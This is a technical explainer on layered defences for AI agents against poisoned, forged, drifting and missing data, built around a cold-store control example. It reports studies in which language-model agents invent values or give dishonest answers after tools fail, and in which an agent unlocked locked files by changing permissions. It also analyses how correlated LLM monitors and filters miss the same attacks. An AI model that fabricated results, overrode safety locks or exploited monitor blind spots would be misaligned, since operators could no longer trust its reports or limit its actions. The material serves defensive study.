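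One compromise is to let the baseline adapt quickly, but only within a fixed distance of the last calibrated value. Suppose it can move by at most 0.3 °C without a person's approval. A reading can then be at most 0.9 °C from the baseline and 1.2 °C from the calibrated value, however long the attacker waits. If all five sensors were off by that much, a room reported at 4 °C would really be at 5.2 °C, which is still safe for the stock. The baseline would follow small seasonal changes automatically, but a person would have to approve the larger change caused by moving a sensor. If a model has no such simple scale, operators can limit how often it retrains and how much its decisions may change each time.

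### What to do after an alarm

The first step after an alarm is to stop automatic updates to the baseline, the memory and the model, so that the agent doesn't learn from the suspect data during the investigation. If the operator decides not to trust a feed in the meantime, the agent has to treat its data as missing.

Next, someone checks the instrument. For sensor 3, they hold a calibrated thermometer next to it and look for recent maintenance, new software or a change of units. For a language-model agent, they check whether the model version, instructions, reasoning setting or list of tools has changed. Anthropic's cases suggest that routine changes are worth checking too, because the company did not at first connect a rise in complaints with an ordinary change to traffic distribution.

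Independent sources help narrow down the cause. If the thermostat's probe and the electricity meter agree with the other four sensors, the problem is probably at sensor 3. If the probe disagrees with all five, the gateway is a more likely cause. If every source shows the same change, the change is probably real, but the model may still handle it well.

To find out, the operator needs true outcomes. In the cold store, staff could record the probe's temperature half an hour after each forecast for a few days, covering both busy and quiet periods. When outcomes are hard to obtain, the operator should randomly select some of the cases to check. If people check only the cases that look most unusual, an attacker can keep them busy with fake ones.

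The results may show that retraining is the wrong response. A worn seal needs replacing, and a model retrained on data from the leaky room would treat the leak as normal. A drifting sensor needs recalibrating, and a change of units needs a conversion in the software. Retraining makes sense when the change is real and likely to last, such as a new loading schedule.

The new training data should come only from periods and sources that have passed these checks, and only after the quarantine that applies to any new training record. Engineers then train a candidate model and compare it with the current one on recent verified cases and on a fixed set of older cases that includes last summer. They should check for individual cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, since a better average can hide them. For the cold store, one new failure to cool a warm room matters more than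 several slightly better forecasts.

If the candidate passes, it can first make forecasts without controlling anything, then control one room before the whole warehouse. Anthropic adopted similar precautions after its 2026 problems, with broader tests, trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable. The engineers should keep the old model available with its baseline and settings, because it may not work with a new baseline. They should also decide in advance what would make them switch back, for example a miss rate above 20% over 100 forecasts, measured against the thermostat's probe.

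## Acting when data is late, missing or rejected

The cold-store agent has to decide every 5 minutes whether to run the compressor, even when staff are investigating a drift alarm, a cable has broken, or one of its checks has rejected a reading. Rejecting a false reading does not reveal the true temperature, so every check needs a rule for what the agent does next.

### Four kinds of gap

A reading can fail to arrive, and the software records it as missing. It can arrive after the decision that needed it. It can be old but look new, as when a gateway loses contact with a sensor and keeps sending the last reading with the current time on it. The software can also fill in a missing reading with a default such as 0.

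A missing reading is the easiest to handle, because ordinary software can detect it. A late reading does little harm if it includes the time of measurement. A default value sent in place of a missing reading is dangerous when it could also be a real measurement. In the cold store, a 0 from one failed sensor lowers the average of five from 4.0 °C to 3.2 °C, and if all five send 0, the room appears to need no cooling for over an hour. Some devices send an impossible value such as −999, which a range check catches if it runs before the averaging. A separate field for whether the reading is valid is better, because no number then has two meanings.

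### A price feed that stopped

In May 2022, Venus Protocol, a program that lends cryptocurrency, lost about $14 million because it relied on an old price that looked current. Borrowers deposit one currency as security and can borrow others against its value. Venus took that value from a feed run by Chainlink, a supplier of price data.

According to Venus Protocol, the price feed for the currency LUNA reached a minimum price at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May, and Chainlink suspended it at $0.107. The market price kept falling, but Venus kept lending as if LUNA were worth $0.107. Its team noticed four hours later, when LUNA traded at about $0.01, and paused the whole service at about 15:15. The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* includes an early statement from Venus about two accounts that had deposited 230 million LUNA. Venus valued the deposit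 at over $24 million, although its market value was about $2.3 million, and the accounts borrowed around $13.5 million. Venus later put the shortfall at about $14.2 million.

Venus made the loans by applying fixed rules, with no AI involved, to a price that was hours out of date. An AI agent would have made the same loans unless something checked the price's age or compared it with the price on another market. Venus promised to add both checks, along with a fallback feed and an automatic pause for any single market without a working feed.

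### Why a reading is missing

Before filling a gap, an engineer has to ask why the reading is missing. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three kinds of missing data by what affects the chance that a value is missing. Let Y be the temperature, X be something the agent records anyway, such as whether the doors are open, and M be 1 if the reading is missing.

| Kind | Chance of a gap, P(M = 1 given X and Y) | Cold-store example |
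|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | The same whatever X and Y are | Radio interference destroys one reading in ten |
| Missing at random | Depends on X but not on Y once X is known | Forklifts block the radio signal when the doors are open |
| Missing not at random | Depends on Y even when X is known | Warm, damp air shorts a sensor's connector |

If readings are missing completely at random, the agent has fewer of them but their average is still right.

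"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the gaps do follow a pattern. Suppose the doors are open 20% of the time, and the room averages 5.5 °C when they are open and 4.0 °C when they are closed. The true average is 4.3 °C. If half the open-door readings disappear, the average of all the remaining readings is 4.17 °C. An engineer can correct this by averaging the open-door and closed-door readings separately and weighting the two averages 20% and 80%, which gives 4.3 °C.

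Missing readings are hard to handle when the sensor fails because the room is warm. If its connector shorts whenever the room passes 6 °C, the log contains no temperature above 6 °C, and a model trained on it learns that the room never gets that warm. Filling the gaps with the average temperature makes this worse, because it records about 4 °C for the rounds when the stock was at risk. The sensor's own readings can't reveal the problem, since they would look the same if the room had stayed cold and the gaps were random. Comparing the temperatures from the fallback thermostat's probe during the gaps with those at other times can reveal it.

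Once engineers know about such a weakness, they can treat a missing reading as evidence about the room's temperature. Suppose the room is above 6 °C in 2% of rounds, and the connector fails in half of those rounds but in only 1% of the others. After one missing reading, the probability that the room is too warm is 0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01), or 51%. The agent should start cooling at once instead of waiting for the sensor to recover.

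### Gaps that attackers cause

An attacker who can't forge a signed reading may still be able to stop it by cutting a cable, jamming a radio link or flooding the gateway with traffic. They can also make the agent throw away good data. Changing one digit of a genuine message makes its signature invalid, and setting the receiver's clock two minutes fast makes every reading look too old under the one-minute rule. Deliberately implausible data works too, as it did against ConfGuard.

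Signatures don't hide the values, so the attacker can also choose which readings to remove. If they delete every reading above the true temperature, the remaining readings all have valid signatures but average 0.3 × √(2/π), or 0.24 °C, too low. If they let through only the lowest tenth of readings, the average is about 0.53 °C too low. They can also wait for an unusually low reading and then block the feed, so that an agent that reuses the last value keeps using that reading.

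Encrypting each reading between the sensor and the program that feeds the model prevents an attacker from choosing which readings to delete based on what they contain. Gaps in the message numbers show how many readings are missing. A sensor that normally loses one reading in a hundred and suddenly loses half needs an inspection, even if the remaining readings look fine.

### How old a reading can be

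Reusing the last reading is safe for a while, because the room cannot warm instantly. To find out how long, assume the worst. Call the last reading r, the largest likely sensor error e, the fastest warming rate v and the temperature at which stock spoils H. If the compressor is off, the room can be as warm as r + e + vt after t minutes. If cooling takes d minutes to work, the room can keep warming for that long after the agent switches the compressor on. The stock is safe if r + e + v(t + d) is at most H, which gives

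t ≤ (H − r − e)/v − d.

For the cold store, e is 0.9 °C, three standard deviations of one sensor's noise. If the last reading was 4 °C and cooling takes effect immediately, the maximum age is (8 − 4 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 31 minutes. If cooling takes 10 minutes to take effect, the maximum age is 21 minutes.

| Last reading | Maximum age if cooling works at once | Maximum age if cooling takes 10 minutes |
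|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 41 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 4 °C | 31 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 5 °C | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 6 °C | 11 minutes | 1 minute |
| 7 °C | 1 minute | None: the compressor should already be on |

A single time limit for all readings would therefore be too strict for a cold room or too loose for a warm one. With a last reading of 4 °C and the longer cooling delay, the agent can miss the rounds at 5, 10 and 15 minutes but has to start cooling at 20 minutes, because the next round comes too late.

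An agent needs to know how old its data will be when its action takes effect. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) defines this age as the evidence's age at the decision plus the time from decision to action. Suppose the agent uses a 2-minute-old reading to switch the compressor off for half an hour. If nothing reconsiders the decision during that time, the reading will be 32 minutes old when the command ends. With a 21-minute limit, the command should last at most 19 minutes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, plans a path through it and cannot stop in time because of the delay before it acts.

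Prices and delivery dates have no maximum rate of change, so the formula doesn't work for them. LUNA, for example, lost about nine-tenths of its last listed price in four hours. Merimi and colleagues use a probability instead. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the chance that it still holds after a time τ is e^(−λτ). Suppose suppliers change about 2% of delivery dates each day. A date confirmed five days before the delivery has a 90% chance of still being right, and one confirmed the day before has a 98% chance. *ChurnBench* (2026), a test of agents that work with changing business data, likewise found that staleness depended on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change, not on the age of the cache as a whole. The price feed therefore needs refreshing far more often than the list of deliveries.

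Refreshing data before a decision can't catch news that arrives afterwards. Merimi and colleagues had a model list, at the time of each decision, the events that would invalidate it. Software then compared incoming notices with this list. It delivered 92% of the notices that should have changed a decision, along with 20 misleading ones. Comparing notices with all the stored background instead delivered every important notice, but also 89 misleading ones. Weaker models still struggled when given the right notices. With exactly the relevant notices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the right final decision 99% of the time and Ministral 8B 59%, on a test where never changing a decision scored 50%. Ministral often abandoned good plans because of disruptions that would have ended before affecting them.

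### Estimating a value or switching source

When one of the five sensors fails, the agent can use the average of the other four, which raises the standard deviation of the average only from 0.13 °C to 0.15 °C. When all five fail, the agent has to estimate the temperature from past readings and physics alone. Twenty minutes after a reading of 4 °C, with the compressor off, a forecast might put the room at 5 °C. But the room could be at 6.9 °C if it warmed at the fastest rate and the last reading was 0.9 °C too low. The agent should use the higher figure when deciding whether to cool.

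Estimates do more damage in the records. If the software writes 5 °C into the log without labeling it as an estimate, engineers will later train a new model on the old model's guesses. Filled-in values also vary less than real ones, so the data looks more certain than it is. Rubin developed multiple imputation for this problem. The engineer fills each gap several times with different plausible values, repeats the analysis on each version and compares the results. The differences show how much the gaps matter, but only if the model used to fill them accounts for why the data is missing. If a sensor fails when warm and the model ignores this, all the versions could be too cold.

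Switching to a second source avoids guessing, but a power cut can disable the sensors and the backup together, and an attacker may block a well-protected source to make the agent use a weaker one. A sensible rule is to let the weaker source increase cooling but never reduce it. Then an attacker who jams the signed sensors and feeds the agent false unsigned readings can at worst run up the electricity bill and perhaps freeze some lettuce. A lower limit on the temperature would prevent the freezing.

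### What language-model agents do when a tool fails

Ordinary software should check the age of data, because language models are poor at it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up, and varied the time before the user's next question. They scored 18 models on how well their decisions about whether to look again matched people's judgments, with guessing scoring 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With timestamps, none scored more than 65%, and most simply looked things up more often, whether or not people thought it necessary.

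Reminding the models that time had passed barely helped. Detailed examples helped a few reasoning models, and extra training helped small open models a lot. Newer models may do better. The scores measure agreement with people, not whether the old data was wrong. Still, a program can subtract one time from another without error, so there is no reason to leave that calculation to the model.

A model that gets no usable value may also invent one. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool that returned nothing usable. Each question was about an exact value from a fictional company system, so the model couldn't know the answer without the tool. With an ordinary instruction to rely on the tool's result, 14.1% of 688 responses were dishonest by the paper's definition. Nearly all stated a value the tool had not supplied, and a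 few gave a false reason for not answering.

The rate of dishonest responses depended mostly on whether the tool reported its failure. No response was dishonest when the tool returned an error or a timeout. When it reported success but the value was unusable, 45.3% of responses were dishonest if the value was blacked out, 23.3% if it was corrupted and 18.6% if it was outdated or expired. None of the nine agent frameworks the team examined had standard instructions for handling a failed tool.

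Sethi and colleagues then told the model to begin each answer with a line marking the retrieval as OK or failed. This cut the rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. A program can read the line and block any answer that is marked as failed or has no such line. But every tool call in the benchmark failed, so a model that always reported failure would have scored perfectly. Before relying on the line, an operator should find out how often it leads the agent to reject good data.

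Incomplete data is harder to handle. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases, in 2,100 runs where a tool was set to fail. The agents recovered in 45.6% of runs, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and confidently gave a wrong answer in 17.3%. When the tool returned only part of the data, they gave a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. DeepSeek-V4, the most careful of the four, gave wrong answers in 5.5% of all its runs and 27.2% of those with partial data.

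The team tried several changes. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a confident wrong answer.

| Change | All failures | Partial data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Instruction never to invent values | 13.7% | 40% |
| Code that checks the answer against tool results | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| The same code, with a stronger model as monitor | 10.8% | 32.1% |
| No written reasoning before acting | 25.6% | 52% |

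An instruction not to invent values can't help when an agent has no sign that its data is incomplete, and half a table can look complete. The code had the same weakness, because the sum of half the rows matches the rows the agent received. In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, only 3.5% of responses to results that broke off early were dishonest, perhaps because the requested value was visibly missing.

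The remedy is to detect the gap before the model reads the data. If the database sends a row count with the rows, a program can count the rows it receives and report an error if the two numbers differ. In the cold store, the program would pass on "no valid reading from sensor 3 since 14:05" instead of an empty field or an old number. Sethi and colleagues suggest reporting hidden failures in this way but have not tested it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that none of the common programs it examined for running models and routing requests to them labels failed tool results, so developers will have to build this reporting themselves.

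Some frameworks retry failed calls automatically. Google's agent toolkit, for example, has an add-on that tries up to three times. Retrying helps with a brief network fault but not with a broken sensor. The last good reading also gets older during retries, so they have to stop when it reaches the maximum age.

### Asking a person

Asking a person works well for rare, unrelated problems but badly when one cause affects many agents at once. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo eventually paused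 the service.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that a wider failure of wireless networks would have left the cars with no help at all. He also suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. To see how fast a queue grows, suppose 100 cold stores lose their feeds at the same moment and one operator needs 5 minutes for each. The fourth store gets an answer after 20 minutes, just within its limit of 21, and the last after more than eight hours.

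A person who answers immediately may still be far away. In October 2026 hackers raised the temperature of refrigeration equipment in hundreds of French supermarkets. At one store, an alarm called the managers at 2 a.m. and the refrigeration engineer arrived at 6 a.m., according to Inside Retail's *What France's fridge hack means for Australian supermarkets*. Every request to a person therefore needs a deadline and a default action if nobody replies, which for the cold store is to cool.

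### Limits and fallbacks outside the model

The attackers in France took over refrigeration controllers and set target temperatures to 50 °C, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*. At one store nobody noticed for about five hours, until a delivery driver found that the sprinklers had flooded the stockroom. France's cybersecurity agency counted around 700 affected retail sites and blamed Iranian military hackers, which Iran rejects, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). The controllers were not AI agents, but an intruder who controls an agent's commands could send the same setting.

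No food store needs a target of 50 °C, so the controller could simply have refused it. That helps only if the intruder can't change the limit. Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe’s Supermarkets* notes that someone with access to a controller may also be able to alter its alarms. ITPro mentions reports that the attackers forced the equipment to defrost constantly, which warms it whatever the target is. At least one limit should therefore act on the temperature itself and run on separate equipment. For the cold store, the whole arrangement could look like this:

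1. The controller accepts only targets from 2 °C to 5 °C. Changing this range requires a key switch on the device.
2. Each command to switch the compressor off expires after the maximum age minus the age of the reading behind it. If the agent crashes or someone cuts its connection, the thermostat takes over.
3. The thermostat starts the compressor at 4.5 °C and stops it at 3.5 °C.
4. If the probe reaches 6 °C, a separate switch disconnects the agent and the defrost heater, starts the compressor and sounds an alarm. Only a person on site can reset it.

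The last threshold is based on the same worst case as the maximum age. If the sensor shows 6 °C but reads 0.9 °C too low, and the temperature rises by 0.1 °C a minute for another 10 minutes, it could reach 7.9 °C, just below the point where stock spoils.

These rules run without a model, so no false reading, planted note or supplier email can get them waived. The agent must not have permission to edit them either. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed their agents to change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on locked files rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because it could unlock them itself. This ability is dangerous when the lock is a safety limit, though it helps when a file was locked by accident. Trading agents need similar limits on order size and losses, but Wang and Saxena found no fully automated safeguards of this kind in the 15 published designs they rated.

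### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is nearly always safe for an agent that writes reports, but for a car it depends on where the car is. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the streets of Wuhan. Some were on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). The police blamed a "system failure" and were still looking for the cause when Reuters (2026) reported it the next day. It is therefore not clear whether a safety rule stopped the cars or the software broke, but the danger to passengers was the same either way. Smith argues that a car which pauses in a moving lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a safe state.

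The stock in a cold store can spoil in 40 minutes if the compressor is off, and may freeze if the compressor is always on. "Halt" should therefore mean that the agent stops and the thermostat keeps controlling the compressor.

Halts can also fail without anyone noticing. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes four trading agents whose software was supposed to close a position automatically once it reached a set loss or profit. A deliberate change of settings disabled this from 13 to 25 August, during the largest price rise of the trial. Other processes closed 30 positions in that period. Leaving those trades out turns one agent's total from a gain of 9.9 percentage points into a loss of 4.7. The outage happened to make that agent's results look better, so anyone judging the safeguard by its profits would have thought the safeguard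 was working.

When that software restarted, it recorded old stop-loss exits at the prices originally set. The cold-store agent could make a similar mistake if an hour of delayed readings arrived at once and it treated each one as current. It should log the readings under their original times but not act on any that are past their maximum age. It should also wait for three good rounds in a row that agree with the thermostat's probe before taking back control. Otherwise a loose cable could switch control back and forth every 5 minutes.

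## Which layer catches which threat, and how the layers work together

The cold-store thermostat can take over from the agent, but it can't detect whether a sensor is broken, a supplier has lied or the door seal has worn out. Other layers have to detect these problems, and each works against only some of the four threats. In the table, a layer "prevents" a threat if it keeps the bad data away from the agent, "detects" a threat if it helps software or a person notice it, and "limits" a threat if it reduces the harm. A layer that does none of these "misses" the threat.

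| Layer | Poisoning | Evasion | Drift | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source authentication | Prevents records from forged senders; misses false records from genuine ones | Prevents changes on the way; misses a sensor with an ice pack on it | Misses: an ageing sensor's signatures stay valid | Detects: message numbers reveal losses and timestamps reveal delays |
| Value checks | Limits: extreme values never reach the log, but slow changes do | Detects values that contradict physics or an independent sensor; misses forgeries that fit both | Detects one sensor moving away from the rest; misses a changed relation between inputs and outcomes | Detects frozen or impossible values; misses an old value that looks normal |
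| Corroboration | Limits: unconfirmed claims stay out of memory | Detects a false claim that an independent source contradicts; misses one that every source repeats | Misses: every fact can be right while the model is out of date | Limits: a second source may have the missing fact |
| Controls on stored records | Prevents the agent from saving some false records; limits the rest through quarantine, voting and rollback | Misses it in the current decision, but can keep the false value out of memory | Misses: an old copy can even bring back outdated knowledge | Limits: labels keep estimates from passing as measurements |
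| Drift monitoring | Detects large or sudden shifts; misses slow ones if the baseline follows them | Misses a single false input; detects a lasting bias | Detects, once true outcomes arrive | Misses, unless it also tracks how often data is missing |
| Gap handling | Misses: a poisoned record looks complete | Limits: gives the agent a safe response after a check rejects a value | Misses: the data keeps arriving | Detects gaps and limits their harm through a maximum age |
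| Action limits with fallback | Limits harm whatever the agent has learned | Limits harm whatever the agent reads | Limits harm until the limits themselves are out of date | Limits: the thermostat takes over |

Only the last row has no "misses", because a limit on the compressor works even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. That row also has no "detects", so if the thermostat were the only protection, the store could run for a year on false readings while the electricity bills rose and the training log filled with bad data.

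The limits also have to restrict actions by their effects, not by whether they fit the agent's task. Choi and colleagues found that checks on an agent's output did little against forged data, because the agent still did what its user wanted, but with the wrong facts. Of the 14 cases flagged in their tests, only one came with the right explanation. The other 13 came with unrelated ones, which could easily mislead a reviewer.

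### What each check relies on

Every check compares data with a reference, and it helps only if the attacker does not control that reference. A signature check needs the signing key to stay secret, the median of five sensors needs at least three of them to be uncompromised, and corroboration needs a second source that did not copy the claim from the first.

This explains most of the cells that contain two answers. Signatures stop an intruder at the gateway but don't detect an ice pack on one sensor. Comparing the sensors reveals the ice pack, but it doesn't reveal an intruder who lowers all five readings. Someone who puts ice packs on three sensors defeats both checks, which leaves only the thermostat's probe as a check.

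Likewise, drift monitoring defends against poisoning only if its baseline dates from before the attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing user feedback with a baseline, which would reveal, for example, a 400% rise in five-star ratings from a single region.

An accident can also defeat two checks at once, as when a power cut disables both a sensor and its backup. A defender can therefore list what each check relies on and which people and faults could change it. Checks with the same entry should count as one check.

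### How the 2026 surveys assign defences

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks by the part of the agent they target and by how long they take to work. Seven parts and four timescales make a grid of 28 cells. Seven cells have no published defence, and three of those contain documented attacks. Six of the seven undefended cells involve slow attacks, which build up across sessions or lie dormant.

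The survey and the table above mostly agree where they overlap. Chu notes that signed messages from a compromised sender pass undetected, and that checking a memory against several sources works only if more than half of them are honest. The survey recommends combining four controls against poisoned memory: restricted writing, agreement between sources, a record of each entry's origin, and retrieval that ranks entries by trust. The remaining risk is that several sources agree on the malicious entry.

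Chu also argues that a control in one part of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another part. Even if that is right, a control can reduce harm without detecting an attack, as a limit on the compressor does for poisoned memory. The grid warrants some caution because it counts claimed coverage, and one person did all the classifying. Chu's complaint that no benchmark tests attacks across sessions is partly out of date, because the memory experiments by Dash, Gao and their colleagues appeared a few months later.

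*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns defences to the stages of an agent's work: perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. It calls the layers "complementary, not substitutable" and says that controls on actions alone can't fully neutralise poisoned input. This fits the "limits" in the bottom row of the table. The paper also lists a drawback for each stage. For example, controls on actions reduce the agent's autonomy and sometimes block harmless actions, and careful updating slows improvement.

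Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, likewise conclude that no single defence protects every part of an agent. They match checks on the origin of data to poisoning and adversarial training to evasion. They also suggest restricting what outsiders can learn by querying a model, a defence the table leaves out. Many evasion attacks work by trying an input, reading the model's confidence score and adjusting the input, so rounding the scores or limiting the number of queries slows the attacker. For attacks on physical objects, such as stickers on road signs, they favour comparing readings from different kinds of sensor.

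The surveys are less useful for drifting and missing data, the two threats that need no attacker. Chu uses "drift" for a gradual change in the agent's own behaviour, and leaves out attacks on models that read images or tables of measurements. Neither Chu's 15 classes of defence nor Qi and colleagues' table includes a defence against late or missing data. Chu's minimal set of defences ends with human review of irreversible actions but has no fallback, so an operator who installed only that set would still need a rule for when a feed stops sending data.

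### Why two layers can be worth little more than one

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In general, if each has a miss rate p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

With p = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get past both layers, so the second layer removes less than half of what the first one missed, instead of the nine-tenths it would remove if the layers failed independently. At a correlation of 1, the layers always fail together and 10% of attacks get through, the same as with one layer.

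Correlations near 0.5 occur in practice. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks that approve or block an agent's proposed actions, using 560 actions they should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, a correlation of about 0.43. A list of text-matching rules missed 13.4% by itself, more than either judge, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

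The rules helped because they failed on different actions from the other checks, but that isn't enough on its own. They missed 53% of a set of cloud-computing actions they were not written for. When Yang added rules for that area, the rules' own miss rate fell by about a fifth. However, the three-judge combinations in the test had already caught every action the new rules caught, so the new rules added nothing to those combinations. A defender who chooses the check with the best individual score may therefore get one that duplicates what the other checks already do.

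Human programmers with similar training also make similar mistakes in the same hard places. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In a later experiment with language models, a majority vote of five improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models get more capable. Replacing two judges with better ones may therefore reduce the number of errors each misses but make them more likely to miss the same ones.

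Two checks can tend to miss the same attacks even when they work in completely different ways, because some attacks are hard for both. Suppose 80% of attacks are crude and each check misses 2.5% of them, while 20% are careful and each check misses 40%. Each check then misses 10% of attacks overall. If the checks fail independently within each group, both miss 0.06% of the crude attacks and 16% of the careful ones. Together they miss 3.25% of all attacks, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all attacks. An adaptive attacker sends only careful attacks, so 16% get through. None of the attacks in Yang's test adapted to the checks, so the 1.3% is weak evidence of how the checks would perform against an attacker who studies both the rules and the judge.

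Multiplying miss rates also assumes that each layer can detect the attack at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) illustrates this with assumed rates for an office assistant. If the model misses 40% of a user's malicious instructions, an input filter 30% and an output filter 50%, then 6% get through (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). But a request for a document that the user has no right to see passes all three every time, and only permissions on the document stop it. Likewise, "misses" in the table of layers means a miss rate of 100%. False alarms also accumulate with every layer. In the same example, the two filters together wrongly block 4.9% of ordinary requests.

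In the cold store, the range limit, the rate limit and the median all use readings that come through the gateway. If an intruder at the gateway slowly lowers every reading, all three checks fail together (a correlation of 1), and a fourth check on the same readings wouldn't help.

### Five layers on a drone swarm

Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, built a set of layers and tested them against increasingly capable attackers. In their simulation, three drones collect data from 20 ground sensors. Every 5 seconds, the language model Qwen3-8B reads a report of each sensor's backlog (the data packets waiting there), battery charge and radio signal loss, then decides which sensor each drone should visit.

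A sensor can hold 60 packets. It receives an average of 2.6 per round and transfers up to 24 when a drone visits. Each run lasts 30 rounds, and its penalty is the number of packets lost because a sensor was full plus the number of failed transmissions. The team ran every condition 30 times, using the same 30 sets of random events for each condition, so it could compare the conditions run by run.

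The attacker tries to make the drones waste visits by multiplying or dividing reported values by up to three, so that some sensors look urgent and others unimportant. The simplest attacker has no key and alters reports in transit. Each stronger attacker can get past a layer that stops a weaker one.

| Layer | What it does | What it relies on | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Checks a message authentication code, a counter and physical ranges | A secret key | An intruder in the reporting software, who has the key |
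| Prediction check | Compares signal loss and battery charge with calculated values | Sensor positions, planned flight paths and the record of visits | The same intruder, changing only the backlogs |
| Backlog check | Tests whether each backlog changed by a possible amount | The drones' own delivery receipts | Changes small enough to stay within the thresholds |
| Neglect limit | Sends a drone to any sensor that would otherwise go more than 18 rounds without a visit | The record of visits | Schedules that visit every sensor in time but still choose badly |
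| Fallback | Hands control to a simple scheduler when more than 60% of the last five rounds had a rejection | The record of visits and the last accepted backlogs | Attacks that cause few rejections |

The backlog check works even though nothing else measures the backlog. Suppose a sensor holds 40 packets and the intruder multiplies the count by 1.3, reporting 52. A drone then collects 24 packets while 3 new ones arrive, leaving 19, which the intruder reports as about 25. Taking 24 from the reported 52 leaves 28, so the second report implies that about −3 packets arrived, which is impossible. The check would fail if the intruder could also falsify the delivery receipts, so these travel over a separate link.

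The table shows the mean cost and how often all three drones went exactly where the attacker wanted.

| Attacker | Active layers | Mean cost | Rounds that followed the attacker's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.9 | |
| None | All five | 41.0 | |
| Alters reports in transit | None | 125.0 | 6.6% |
| Alters reports in transit | Authentication | 224.0 | 0.1% |
| Alters reports in transit | Authentication and fallback | 89.4 | 0.2% |
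| Alters reports in transit | Neglect limit | 93.1 | 6.9% |
| Alters reports in transit | Authentication and neglect limit | 165.5 | 0.0% |
| Controls the reporting software | Authentication | 126.4 | 7.0% |
| Controls the reporting software | Authentication and prediction check | 220.1 | 0.2% |
| Controls the reporting software | All five | 89.6 | 0.2% |
| Changes only the backlogs | All five | 40.9 | 0.1% |
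| Knows the first four layers | All five | 43.2 | 0.1% |
| Plants a false memory | All five | 38.0 | 1.6% |

### Why detecting the attack did more harm than missing it

Authentication rejected every forged report and took away nearly all of the attacker's control over the schedule. The cost still rose from 125 to 224, because after each rejection the software gave the model the last report it had accepted. The attack lasted almost the whole run, so no new report passed, and the model kept planning from the backlogs recorded at the start. The drones went back to sensors that had been busy then, while others filled up and lost data. The forged reports still contained current values for the sensors the attacker had left alone, which may be why accepting them did less damage.

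The prediction check had the same effect on the intruder with the key, raising the cost from 126 to 220. Its alarms were also hard to interpret, because only about one rejection in 15 came from the current forgery. The rest came from comparisons with values that the software had frozen in earlier rounds. Similarly, one rejection by ConfGuard's monitor left the history out of date and led to more rejections.

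Adding the fallback reduced the cost to 89, which is less than half the cost with authentication alone but still more than twice the normal 40. The fallback ignores the live reports and favours sensors that have waited longest, and it was in control for 93% of the rounds. The team never ran it for a whole run without an attack, so we can't tell how much of the excess comes from the attack and how much from its cruder scheduling. When the intruder with the key started a third of the way into the run, the cost with all five layers was only about 1.5 times normal, so the cost depends heavily on how long the attack lasts.

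The neglect limit detected nothing, and the attacker's schedule went through as often as before, but the limit still reduced the cost to 93, nearly as low as authentication with the fallback. The attack had added 85 to the cost, and the limit removed 32 of that, or 37.5%, by changing the schedule in just 59 of 900 rounds. A second rule, which capped the share of visits going to any two sensors, never took effect because the attack changed which sensors the drones neglected without concentrating the visits on a few. The neglect limit was based on the harm itself, a sensor left too long without a visit, so it didn't depend on correctly predicting what an attack would look like.

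Authentication alone looks best on attack success rate, but the costs favor keeping the neglect limit as well. In the cold store, the equivalent measures are how often an attacker controls the compressor and how long the stock spends above 8 °C. A controller that rejected every false reading but kept reusing an old reading of 4 °C would score perfectly on the first measure and ruin the food.

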